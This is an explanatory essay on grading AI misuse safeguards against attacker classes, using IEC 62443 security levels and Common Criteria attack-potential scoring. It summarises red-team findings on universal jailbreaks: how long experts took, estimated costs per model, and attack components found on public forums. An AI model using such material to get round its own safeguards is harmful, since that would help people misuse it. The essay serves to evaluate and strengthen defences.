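# Using IEC 62443 security levels and Common Criteria attack potential to grade AI misuse safeguards

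## The problem: safeguards are called strong without saying against whom

Companies that offer large AI models to the public build safeguards, which are measures to stop people from getting harmful help from the models, chiefly with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers publish claims about how well their safeguards hold, and outside testers publish the results of trying to get past them. But the claims have no common unit and often leave out who the attacker was. Engineers who protect power stations and payment cards met this problem long ago. They grade protection by the attacker it has to withstand, using two families of standards, IEC 62443 for industrial control systems and the Common Criteria for information technology products. Whether these grades would work for AI safeguards is an open question.

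Misuse is narrower than harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a pupil asks a chatbot to write a note in a parent's voice excusing an absence from school. The model writes a convincing note, which the pupil signs and hands in. The model did what it was built to do, so the problem is the user rather than a bug.

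A wrong date in the note would have been an ordinary mistake. Shah and colleagues expect standard engineering practice, such as testing, to handle mistakes well because there is no adversary behind them. In misuse there is an adversary, in this case the pupil, who rewords the request and tries again if the model refuses. How well a safeguard works therefore depends partly on the pupil.

### What each layer costs an attacker

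The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that developers typically stack several safeguards as complementary layers rather than rely on one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the same arrangement using the military term "defense in depth". Each layer makes misuse harder for an attacker.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests it should decline until it declines similar ones too. The Forum concedes that this training changes surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place. An attacker therefore looks for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, by trying wordings the training did not cover. Finding one takes patience and a number of failed attempts, or almost no effort if somebody has already posted one that works. More refusal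 training also makes the model less useful to everyone else, since an overcautious model starts turning away people with ordinary medical questions.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model, estimate whether it is harmful, and block it if the estimate is high enough. Some read the model's internal activity instead of the text. The attacker now needs a prompt that both draws the answer out of the model and passes the classifier, which is a good deal harder than doing either alone. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model with and without the outer classifiers. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without them rarely refused the requests in one of its benchmarks. Variants with the full production safeguards consistently refused them, so testing only those variants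 would not have revealed the weak layer underneath. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

Other layers control who gets access. An identity check forces an attacker to give a real name or obtain a convincing false one, and it makes a second account harder to open after the attacker loses the first. Developers can also give different users different versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If a developer keeps a less restricted form for vetted users, an attacker who wants to use it has to pass as one of them or get in through someone who already has access. The Forum suggests security requirements for vetted users to guard against the second route.

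Monitoring can pick up patterns over time that no single message would show. Staff may review what the automatic systems flag, and the Forum considers human reviewers slow but potentially harder to exploit than those systems. A developer that catches a user can end the session or close the account, and in severe cases may go to the police. For anyone planning a serious crime, being exposed is probably much worse than losing an account.

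Patching limits how long an attacker can use a jailbreak. A developer who learns of one, perhaps by paying outsiders a bounty to report them, can close it, and the attacker then has to find another.

Most of this assumes that the model runs on the developer's own servers. Some developers instead release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that users can cheaply remove a released model's refusal training and disable the other components, and that the developer cannot patch a copy someone else is running.

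### Universal jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use to an attacker. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, so the attacker can keep asking. Testers define "universal" differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. AISI's definition is looser, requiring only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests, but when AISI compares different systems, it also requires answers nearly as accurate as those a similar model without safeguards would give.

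Even the word "jailbreak" is open to dispute. Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

Getting a model to answer also doesn't necessarily bring someone closer to a weapon. Uplift is how much closer a model brings an actor to a harmful result than the tools they already have, such as a search engine, so it depends on who is asking. In one AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A specialist who could already write the protocol would presumably gain less, perhaps only some saved time.

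### Strong against whom?

A good burglary safe is rated by how many minutes it resists someone with particular tools. Its door might hold for fifteen minutes against someone with hand tools and a drill, perhaps two minutes against a crew with a cutting torch, and all afternoon against a child. A buyer can use that rating, but calling the door "robust" without saying against whom would tell the buyer almost nothing.

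AI safeguards vary at least as widely. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert work and a new universal jailbreak. AISI links this kind of progress to the extra layers that several companies had added, though a comparison of two systems cannot show which layer was responsible. By that point AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

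FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attack techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

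Each of these numbers applies to a particular kind of attacker. The dollar figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are for someone making little effort; for some models, real expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The seven hours is how long a professional took, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. That is surely right for a novice working alone, but one who copies the professional's finished attack doesn't have to develop one. FAR.AI found that about fifteen minutes of searching public forums and code repositories turned up the building blocks of some working jailbreaks.

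A safeguard's strength also depends on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Averaging the two times would misrepresent the model's resistance to both kinds of request.

Ordinary safety scores don't show which attackers a safeguard can stop. They measure how often a model gives harmful answers when people simply ask, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that two systems with similar scores can differ substantially in how easily an attacker gets past their safeguards. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on the computing effort that jailbreaks require, borrows from the economics of security the principle that a vulnerability is meaningful in practice only relative to a realistic attacker's budget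 and incentives.

Shah and colleagues give their red team, the people who play the adversary, extra advantages because a real attacker might try much harder than the testers do. For example, the team might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face deliberately loosened ones. This is sensible, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to interpret. A result of seven hours means something different if the team had inside knowledge, so readers need to know whether it did.

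This becomes a practical problem when somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames that decision as choosing metrics and setting thresholds on them for a given level of risk. In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare. Governments lack one too. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising in response to fears about Claude Fable 5, the model at the center of a suspension that same month.

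### Two older ways of grading

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for computers that control industrial equipment such as valves and motors. The International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Society of Automation develop it jointly, and *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of industrial security, treats it as the international benchmark. One part covers the security program that a plant's operator runs. Others cover how manufacturers develop components and what those components must be able to do, from checking who is logging in to staying available under attack. The series also defines four security levels, which are the feature useful for grading. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a manufacturer's guide, matches each level to a type of attacker, described by skills, motivation, means and resources.

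The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, cover information technology products from smart cards to operating systems. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) reproduces the underlying model, in which owners have assets they value and threat agents may want to abuse those assets. A vendor writes down what its product protects and against what, a laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body decides whether to certify it. Buyers and regulators can then demand a given level of assurance, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3:2023* (2023) describes. Evaluators work from a companion volume, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). They also score the effort an attack needs, and call that score attack potential.

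IEC 62443 classifies attackers, while the Common Criteria score attacks. A designer can describe a class of attacker before any attack has happened, but an attack can be scored only after somebody has carried it out or at least planned it in detail. A safe's rating in tools and minutes is an attack score. A jeweler choosing a safe needs that score, a description of the burglars who are likely to come, and some reason to believe they will have no better tools than those used in the rating. With AI, the link between who the attackers are and what they can do looks weak, since one skilled person can do the difficult work and give the result to thousands who could not have done it.

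No published standard appears to apply either method to AI misuse safeguards. Using them that way is an untested proposal and may not work. *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes near it but organizes risk management by activity, stage of development and attackers' techniques. GovAI comes closest, with a sketch of "safeguard levels", which it describes as preliminary, for judging whether a deployed model's safeguards are adequate against different threat actors.

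The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether grades like these can set a design target for an AI safeguard, meaning a stated attacker class and a pass rule that the safeguard must meet before a developer releases the model. The second is whether the classes fit the people who seek help with weapons. Three kinds of actor matter most: a novice with little relevant training, a skilled individual or small team, and a state program. The industrial levels rank attackers by their ability to break into a control system. Someone who wants a weapon from an AI model needs to get past the safeguards and also make use of the answer. A person may have either skill without the other, such as a trained virologist who can't jailbreak a model.

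## IEC 62443: four levels defined by the attacker

Part 3-3 of IEC 62443, which covers whole systems, defines the four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, gives these definitions:

| Level | Kind of violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
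|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| IEC SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

IEC SL 1 covers people who aren't deliberately attacking the system, such as a visitor who idly presses buttons or a technician who plugs a laptop into the wrong socket. IEC SL 2 and above cover deliberate attackers. Those at IEC SL 3 and IEC SL 4 have the same means and skills and differ only in resources and motivation.

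These definitions don't mention hackers, criminals or governments; other people have added those labels. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts disgruntled employees at IEC SL 2 along with "script kiddies", who run attack tools that others wrote. It puts hacktivists and organized crime at IEC SL 3, and nation-states at IEC SL 4. The labels are easy to remember but don't always fit the definitions. A disgruntled employee with twenty years at the plant has very specific skills and may be highly motivated, which doesn't match IEC SL 2. A government can also break in by simple means when those are enough. A vendor who advertises IEC SL 4 as protection against nation-states is therefore interpreting the standard.

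The four traits also rise together, so no level describes an attacker with little skill and a lot of motivation. This gap may matter a good deal when grading safeguards against people who seek help with weapons.

### How a plant gets its levels

Under part 3-2, a plant's owner divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. At a water works, the controllers that dose chlorine might form one zone and the office computers another, with the network link between them as a conduit. Dividing the system this way limits how far an intruder can get from where they first broke in. The owner must then assess the risk to each zone and conduit and set a separate target level for each, according to Singapore Standards' *Draft SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026), which adopts the international text unchanged.

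The assessment has two stages. The owner first makes a rough estimate of the risk from the plant's existing hazard analyses and compares it with the risk the company will tolerate. If the estimate is higher, the owner does a detailed assessment. ISAGCA explains that part 3-2 leaves the exact method to the owner. Two companies with identical water works could therefore set different targets and both follow the standard.

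The target level (SL-T) is the level the owner wants. The capability level (SL-C) is the level a product can provide when properly installed and configured, and the achieved level (SL-A) is the level the plant actually has. A controller capable of IEC SL 3 achieves much less if the installer leaves its login switched off.

The achieved level can also be higher than the equipment alone would allow. For example, if an old controller cannot verify who is using it, the owner can put a newer device in front of it that can. In its account of the series, IEC accepts such a substitute as a "compensating countermeasure", partly so that plants can keep old equipment running for many years.

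Sources differ on when the achieved level is determined. In the introduction to part 3-3, IEC (2013) derives it by checking a design against the list of requirements. ISAGCA describes measuring it once the plant is in operation. Only the later measurement would reveal the login that the installer left off. AI developers would face the same choice of when to measure, because a safeguard that does well in a test may do worse after release if the developer has since changed its settings.

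### Seven levels for each zone

The series groups its technical requirements into seven foundational requirements, and a zone has a level for each. IEC writes these levels as a vector of seven numbers and gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) as an example. The table below uses that vector as the target for the chlorine zone. The last column is invented and shows what an inspector might find after installation.

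| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establishing who or what is connecting | 3 | 1 |
| Use control | Limiting each user to permitted actions | 3 | 1 |
| System integrity | Preventing unauthorized changes | 3 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | Keeping information secret | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted data flow | Separating networks and limiting traffic between them | 2 | 3 |
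| Timely response to events | Reporting violations and acting on them | 1 | 3 |
| Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running | 3 | 3 |

The zone falls short of its target on the first three rows, which are the ones that stop a stranger from changing the dose. The average, minimum and maximum don't show this, because both columns average about 2.3 and range from 1 to 3. The zone makes up the average partly by keeping the pump readings extremely secret, which the owner never asked for.

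A single number misleads even as a summary of the target alone. The owner has decided that secrecy and a fast response matter less in this zone than control over the pumps, but a reader who saw only the lowest value, 1, would get the impression that the owner worries only about accidents.

An AI safeguard might need a vector too, perhaps with one entry for each subject, because the same model can withstand attack far longer on some subjects than on others.

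### User authentication from IEC SL 1 to IEC SL 4

Part 4-2 applies the seven headings to individual components such as controllers and network switches. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a European draft amendment to that part, specifies what a component must do to pass each requirement at each level. The first requirement it lists is the authentication of human users.

At IEC SL 1 the component has to identify and authenticate people on every external interface they can use. A shared account is enough, so everybody on the night shift can log in as "operator" with the same password. At IEC SL 2 each person needs their own identity. *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024), a paper by the ISA Security Compliance Institute, explains that with shared accounts it may be impossible to establish afterward who did what. IEC SL 3 adds multifactor authentication,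 so someone who steals a password also needs a second factor, such as a hardware token. For IEC SL 4 the draft adds no requirement and refers back to IEC SL 3.

Under this requirement, an attacker with extended resources and high motivation therefore faces the same login as one with moderate resources and motivation. The requirement for components to authenticate one another follows a similar pattern. It doesn't apply at IEC SL 1, and ISASecure warns that a system without this ability trusts all its components, which makes it much easier for an attacker to impersonate one. The requirement applies from IEC SL 2, and IEC SL 3 also requires unique identities. In the draft's summary of levels, the kind of feature doesn't change at IEC SL 4.

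IEC SL 4 does add a few requirements elsewhere in part 4-2. ISASecure counts 50 requirements in the whole part for IEC SL 1, 93 for IEC SL 2, 116 for IEC SL 3 and 122 for IEC SL 4. One requirement can be much harder to meet than another, so these counts don't measure strength. Still, six extra requirements seem unlikely to be all that separates a defense against attackers with moderate resources from one against attackers with extended resources.

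### What a certificate shows

Independent bodies, rather than the IEC itself, carry out certification, and they mostly assess whether a product has the features on the list. Part 3-3 contains only functional requirements, and suppliers can decide how to meet them. The IEC describes project designers using those requirements "as a checklist".

CENELEC's draft sets out a full procedure for evaluating components. The evaluator reviews the supplier's documents, including a threat model, an inventory of the software inside the product and the results of the supplier's tests, but is not required to attack the product. Some steps require the evaluator to "check" something, which means a simple comparison, and others to "examine" it, which takes expertise. For user authentication, the evaluator would look at a list of the product's interfaces and a description of how each one identifies people, then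 judge whether the tests suited the requirement and whether the results were correct.

Someone still has to test the product, and the draft sorts the tests into three grades. In the lowest grade, testers run automated tools without logging in. They scan for known weaknesses, flood the product with traffic, and feed it malformed data to see whether it crashes, with a guideline of eight hours for each interface and protocol. The middle grade adds tests with a valid login. Only the top grade requires experienced people to attack the product by hand.

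The supplier chooses the grade based on the product's risk assessment, and the evaluator checks whether the choice is appropriate. The security level doesn't determine the grade, so a component with every IEC SL 4 feature could conceivably pass without a manual attack if its supplier made a good enough case that the risk was low.

Even the manual test doesn't simulate the attacker used to define the level. The product passes if the supplier has fixed each problem the testers found or documented why it is irrelevant, and if no remaining weakness exceeds the acceptable risk. The draft calls for a record of the testers' experience and of the "reasonable duration" of their work, but it doesn't require either to match the resources of an IEC SL 3 or IEC SL 4 attacker.

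A supplier with an IEC SL 3 certificate can therefore say that its product has the features the standard prescribes against a moderately resourced attacker. The certificate does not support the claim that the product "withstands" such an attacker, because it can be issued without anyone having attacked the product with those resources.

For industrial equipment the gap may be tolerable, because engineers know roughly how much a second login factor hinders someone with a stolen password. It is much harder to judge an AI safeguard's strength from its presence alone. FAR.AI's cost estimates for a universal jailbreak differed enormously between leading models, though presumably all of them had refusal training. If developers could earn a level by listing their safeguards, all of these models might receive the same one. Evidence from actual attacks would separate them, and the Common Criteria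 bases its attack potential ratings on that kind of evidence.

### The case for IEC SL 2 as a minimum

ISASecure argues that no off-the-shelf component should aim lower than IEC SL 2. IEC SL 1 doesn't address intentional attacks, and the paper cites a growing number of them on industrial systems. In one of its examples, a component at IEC SL 1 may leave a remote session open indefinitely, so an intruder can use it after the engineer has left. In another, the component may have an unprotected factory test interface, which anyone who handles the device on its way to the plant could exploit.

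The institute runs a certification program and represents suppliers and certification bodies as well as plant owners, so it has some interest in demanding certificates. But its argument doesn't depend on that interest, and *OT Security Notes* also recommends IEC SL 2 as a baseline for most industrial sites. Meeting IEC SL 2 takes considerable work, since it adds 43 requirements to the original 50. The paper leaves open when a plant should move up to IEC SL 3 or IEC SL 4.

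The argument also applies to AI misuse, which is deliberate by definition. A safeguard that stopped only accidents would stop none of it, so a scale for AI safeguards modeled on IEC 62443 would have to start at the equivalent of IEC SL 2.

### Enemies or consequences

In November 2025, Caudle criticized the levels, arguing that they should depend on the consequences of an attack rather than on the attacker. If tampering with a town's chlorine pumps could poison its residents, the pumps should be well protected whatever the attacker's skill and resources.

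People who worked on the standard have had similar doubts. In Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, a reviewer of the original part 3-3 complains that the levels describe a threat actor and have no direct link to risk reduction. This is awkward for engineers, who start from a risk analysis. According to the article, a group of experts drew up four possible definitions, two of them based on risk, and there seemed to be a clear preference for risk reduction, but an IEC representative hesitated to support such a large change.

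The article also proposes estimating how likely a defense is to fail if somebody attacks it, because attacks on physical plants are too rare for anyone to estimate how often they will happen. People who test AI safeguards do much the same when they attack a model and record whether they succeed, without knowing how many real attackers will try.

Part 3-2 provides much of the answer to Caudle. Its risk assessment considers consequences before anyone sets a level, using the plant's hazard analyses and the company's limit on tolerable risk. A guide from VDMA, a German engineering industry association, describes an assessment, drawn from part 3-2, in which the owner assigns impact levels and calculates the remaining risk. An owner following this kind of process will normally give the chlorine pumps a higher target level than the canteen's heating, even if the same people might attack both.

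But the reply covers only how an owner chooses a level. A buyer who sees "IEC SL 3" on a data sheet learns about the attacker but not about what happens if that attacker succeeds. The weight given to consequences also depends on which method the owner chooses. An AI developer borrowing the levels would need some equivalent of the plant's hazard analysis as a basis for choosing one.

CENELEC's draft partly addresses the critics' objections by redefining a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". It keeps the four attackers, but now describes a component at IEC SL 3 as reducing the risk of misuse by the attacker instead of protecting against it. This more modest claim better matches what an evaluator can establish from documents and test reports.

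The new wording is not yet in force. CEN-CENELEC (2025), which represents two European standards bodies, presented the amendments as a way to align the series with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. CENELEC gave its members until June 5, 2026 to respond to the draft of part 4-2, and DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project for a German version that began on July 17. The catalogue entry for a companion draft on how suppliers develop their products, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), gives a publication date of August 23, 2027. Under the proposed timetable, countries would have three years to withdraw conflicting national standards once the part 4-2 amendment comes out.

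## Common Criteria: scoring the effort an attack needs

A product can get an IEC 62443 certificate without anyone having attacked it. In a Common Criteria evaluation, a laboratory looks for ways to break the product and works out how much effort each one takes. The product fails if an attack works and takes too little effort.

The vendor states its claims in a security target, which also specifies which parts of the product an accredited laboratory will examine. A router vendor could leave out the remote-management feature, and the laboratory would not test it. The laboratory installs the product according to the vendor's instructions, checks that the security functions work, and searches for weaknesses. A national certification scheme reviews this work before the product gets its certificate.

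*SoK* (Patel, 2026) examines how these evaluations go wrong, drawing on public records and Patel's experience as an evaluator at an American laboratory. According to Patel, a certificate means only that a laboratory examined one version of the product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target. It doesn't cover features the vendor left out or the next software version. An evaluation takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vendors pay because more than thirty countries recognize the certificates, and the United States requires certification for products in its national security systems.

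### The five factors

The current scoring rules are in the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria methodology. The international standard ISO/IEC 18045:2022 has the same content, according to the *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) from CCMB, the board that maintains the Common Criteria. Most new evaluations have had to use the 2022 edition since the end of June 2024, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

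An evaluator rates an attack on five factors and adds up the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
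| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first suspicion of a weakness to the completed attack. Expertise means general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as chip hardware and cryptography.

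Knowledge of the product covers what the attacker has to find out about this specific design. Anyone can get public information from the internet. The developer shares restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within certain teams, and lets only a few people see critical information.

The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and whether anyone is likely to notice. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the owner changes a key every week and the attack on it takes two weeks, for example, there is no window and the attack can't succeed, however it scores on the other factors.

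Standard equipment is easy to buy or download. Specialized equipment takes some effort to obtain, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

The methodology defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but it assigns no points for motivation. It treats motivation mainly as a reason to expect expertise and resources, since a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the skill and equipment needed. IEC 62443 instead lists motivation as a separate trait of each attacker.

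The methodology includes a worked example with a computer terminal that asks for a PIN. Users choose four to six digits, all different, and can't use runs such as 3456. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possible PINs (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 runs). The terminal locks after too many wrong guesses, so an attacker can try at most 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours and score one point for time. Nobody guards the terminals, and a layman can do the guessing with no special equipment or inside knowledge, so the total stays at 1.

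### When a product fails

The total places the attack in one of five bands, named after the attacker it requires. The vendor, for its part, has claimed one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The table shows which levels a product can still meet once an attack with a given score has succeeded:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential required | Levels the product can still meet |
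|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | All five |

A product at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2 has to resist attackers with basic potential. AVA_VAN.3 requires resistance to enhanced-basic potential, AVA_VAN.4 to moderate and AVA_VAN.5 to high. If a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory breaks the product with an attack worth 21 points, an attacker with high potential could do the same. The product therefore fails, however many other attacks it withstood, though it would have passed with a claim of AVA_VAN.4.

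The PIN terminal, with a score of 1, fails at every level. The methodology describes that score as below basic, but its table puts scores from 0 to 9 in the basic band.

The levels also differ in how thoroughly the evaluator must search for vulnerabilities. At AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator should know the flaws that appear in security bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upward, the search extends to conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator concentrates on parts of the design that look suspicious, such as an unusually complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the evaluator must plan and carry out an examination of all the design evidence.

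Attacks that are too hard for the claimed attacker don't count against the product. The methodology's term for the weaknesses behind them is "residual vulnerabilities". FMV, the Swedish certification body, explains that evaluators needn't test whether anyone could exploit them, and that the procedure tends to leave out attacks two or more bands above the claim. A pass at AVA_VAN.3 is therefore very little evidence of what a high-potential attacker could do.

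Vendors can also use the table to set a design target before anyone has attacked the product. They list the attacks that must not succeed, score each one, and choose a level that covers the highest score. If the highest score is in the moderate range, they need at least AVA_VAN.4.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general table has one set of points for the whole attack. Smart cards have a separate table with two sets, one for identification and one for exploitation. This table appears in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The guidance supports a certification scheme that is based on the Common Criteria and that Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe as the first the EU adopted. When ENISA published this version, the EU's certification group had endorsed it, but the European Commission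 had not yet made it binding.

Identification is the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. Exploitation is the work of using the script to repeat the attack on another copy of the product, and the guidance assumes that a different person does it.

According to ENISA, the split helps organizations that rely on certified cards manage the risk of fraud, because they need to know how much effort an attack takes to develop and how much it takes once someone has published the script online. A bank might tolerate an attack that takes an expert a month on every card, but probably not one that took an expert a month to develop and that anyone can now repeat in ten minutes.

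The script often makes the second phase easier. With it, the next attacker can know where on the chip to aim and when, which the original attacker may have spent weeks finding out. Someone with less skill can then repeat the attack. In the extreme case, every card contains the same master key, so extracting it from one card breaks them all and exploitation earns no points.

This assumes that attackers share everything they learn, which ENISA acknowledges is the worst case. Rival criminal groups may keep a profitable method to themselves.

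The evaluator adds the two subtotals because both phases make up the complete attack. The total doesn't show how the points were split between them. An attack with 8 points for identification and 10 for exploitation has the same total as one with 18 and 0, but only the first takes any effort to repeat. A bank would need to see the subtotals to tell the two attacks apart.

### A laser attack on a chip

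ENISA works through an invented example in which an attacker uses a laser to disturb a vulnerable chip and get past its authentication check. The chip has almost no packaging, so exposing it takes little effort.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month | 3 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | Proficient | 2 |
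| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Subtotal | | 8 | | 10 |

The total is 18, which in the smart-card bands means the chip resists only attackers with basic potential. A vendor claiming AVA_VAN.5 would need every successful attack to score at least 31.

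Exploitation scores higher here even though it takes less time, because the smart-card table gives 4 points for up to a week of exploitation and only 2 for up to a week of identification. ENISA doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense to give more points for work that the attacker has to repeat on every card.

The example continues with the same chip in better packaging. If the attacker has to cut through a second component and a layer of resin, the score rises by 3 points to 21, and the chip now resists enhanced-basic attackers. In a third version, another chip is glued on top, and separating the two without damage is extremely difficult. This brings the score to 24, 6 points above the bare chip, but the grade is still enhanced-basic.

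### Giving the testers a head start

Evaluators sometimes work with special product samples. An "open sample" lets them run their own test software without some of the usual countermeasures. On other samples they know the secret key, so they can quickly check whether an attack has recovered it. These samples save months of work, but a criminal wouldn't normally have them. The same difficulty arises when AI developers give a red team advantages that a real attacker would lack.

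ENISA solves this by having the evaluator score the attack twice. For the first score, the evaluator estimates what the attack would take without the special samples. For the second, the evaluator rates the work as the laboratory did it and adds points for the samples, from 0 if anyone can get them to 9 if they never leave the developer's organization. The lower score normally counts. If the attack would be impractical without the samples, the evaluator can disregard the second score under certain conditions, including a formal statement from the developer that the test function isn't accessible on devices in the field.

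The laboratory's own experience shouldn't lower the score either. An evaluator who attacked a similar chip last year may have the tools ready, but the rating has to reflect how hard the attack would be for someone outside the laboratory.

### The points are conventions

The Common Criteria methodology warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. They look more like negotiated values than measurements. More than six months of work earns 19 points and a team of experts in different fields earns 8, but no experiment established that the first should count more than twice as much as the second.

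A third table shows how much room there is for choice. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers equipment with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours. An expert earns 5 points for identification on a smart card but only 2 on one of these devices. The thresholds differ as well:

| Product resists attackers up to | General table | Smart cards | Devices with security boxes |
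|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–9 | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-basic | 14–19 | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more | 35 or more |

An attack that scores 25 points is therefore compatible with the highest grade under the general table but not under the other two. Scores from different tables aren't comparable, so a score is useless to a reader who doesn't know which table it came from.

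The laser attack shows how much a grade can depend on a threshold. A rough calculation with the general table gives the attack 4 points for a month's work, 3 for a proficient attacker and 4 for specialized equipment. The total is 11, so the chip resists basic attackers, as it does under the smart-card rules. If finding and repeating the attack took five weeks instead of four, the time would earn 7 points, and the new total of 14 would move the chip up a grade.

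Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a week. For devices with security boxes, ENISA defines a week as 40 working hours and counts only a third of any time a machine runs unattended. A tool's category can also differ between domains. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire the inside of a chip, is bespoke equipment for smart cards, but the guidance on security boxes lists such systems as specialized.

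Adding the factors is a simplification, because one can often replace another. An attacker with better equipment may need less time, and an expert may not need the confidential design documents. According to the methodology, several weaknesses that are each hard to exploit alone can also combine into an easier attack. Evaluators can depart from the table to account for things like a lucky accident, but they have to justify it.

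### Attacks that nobody thought of

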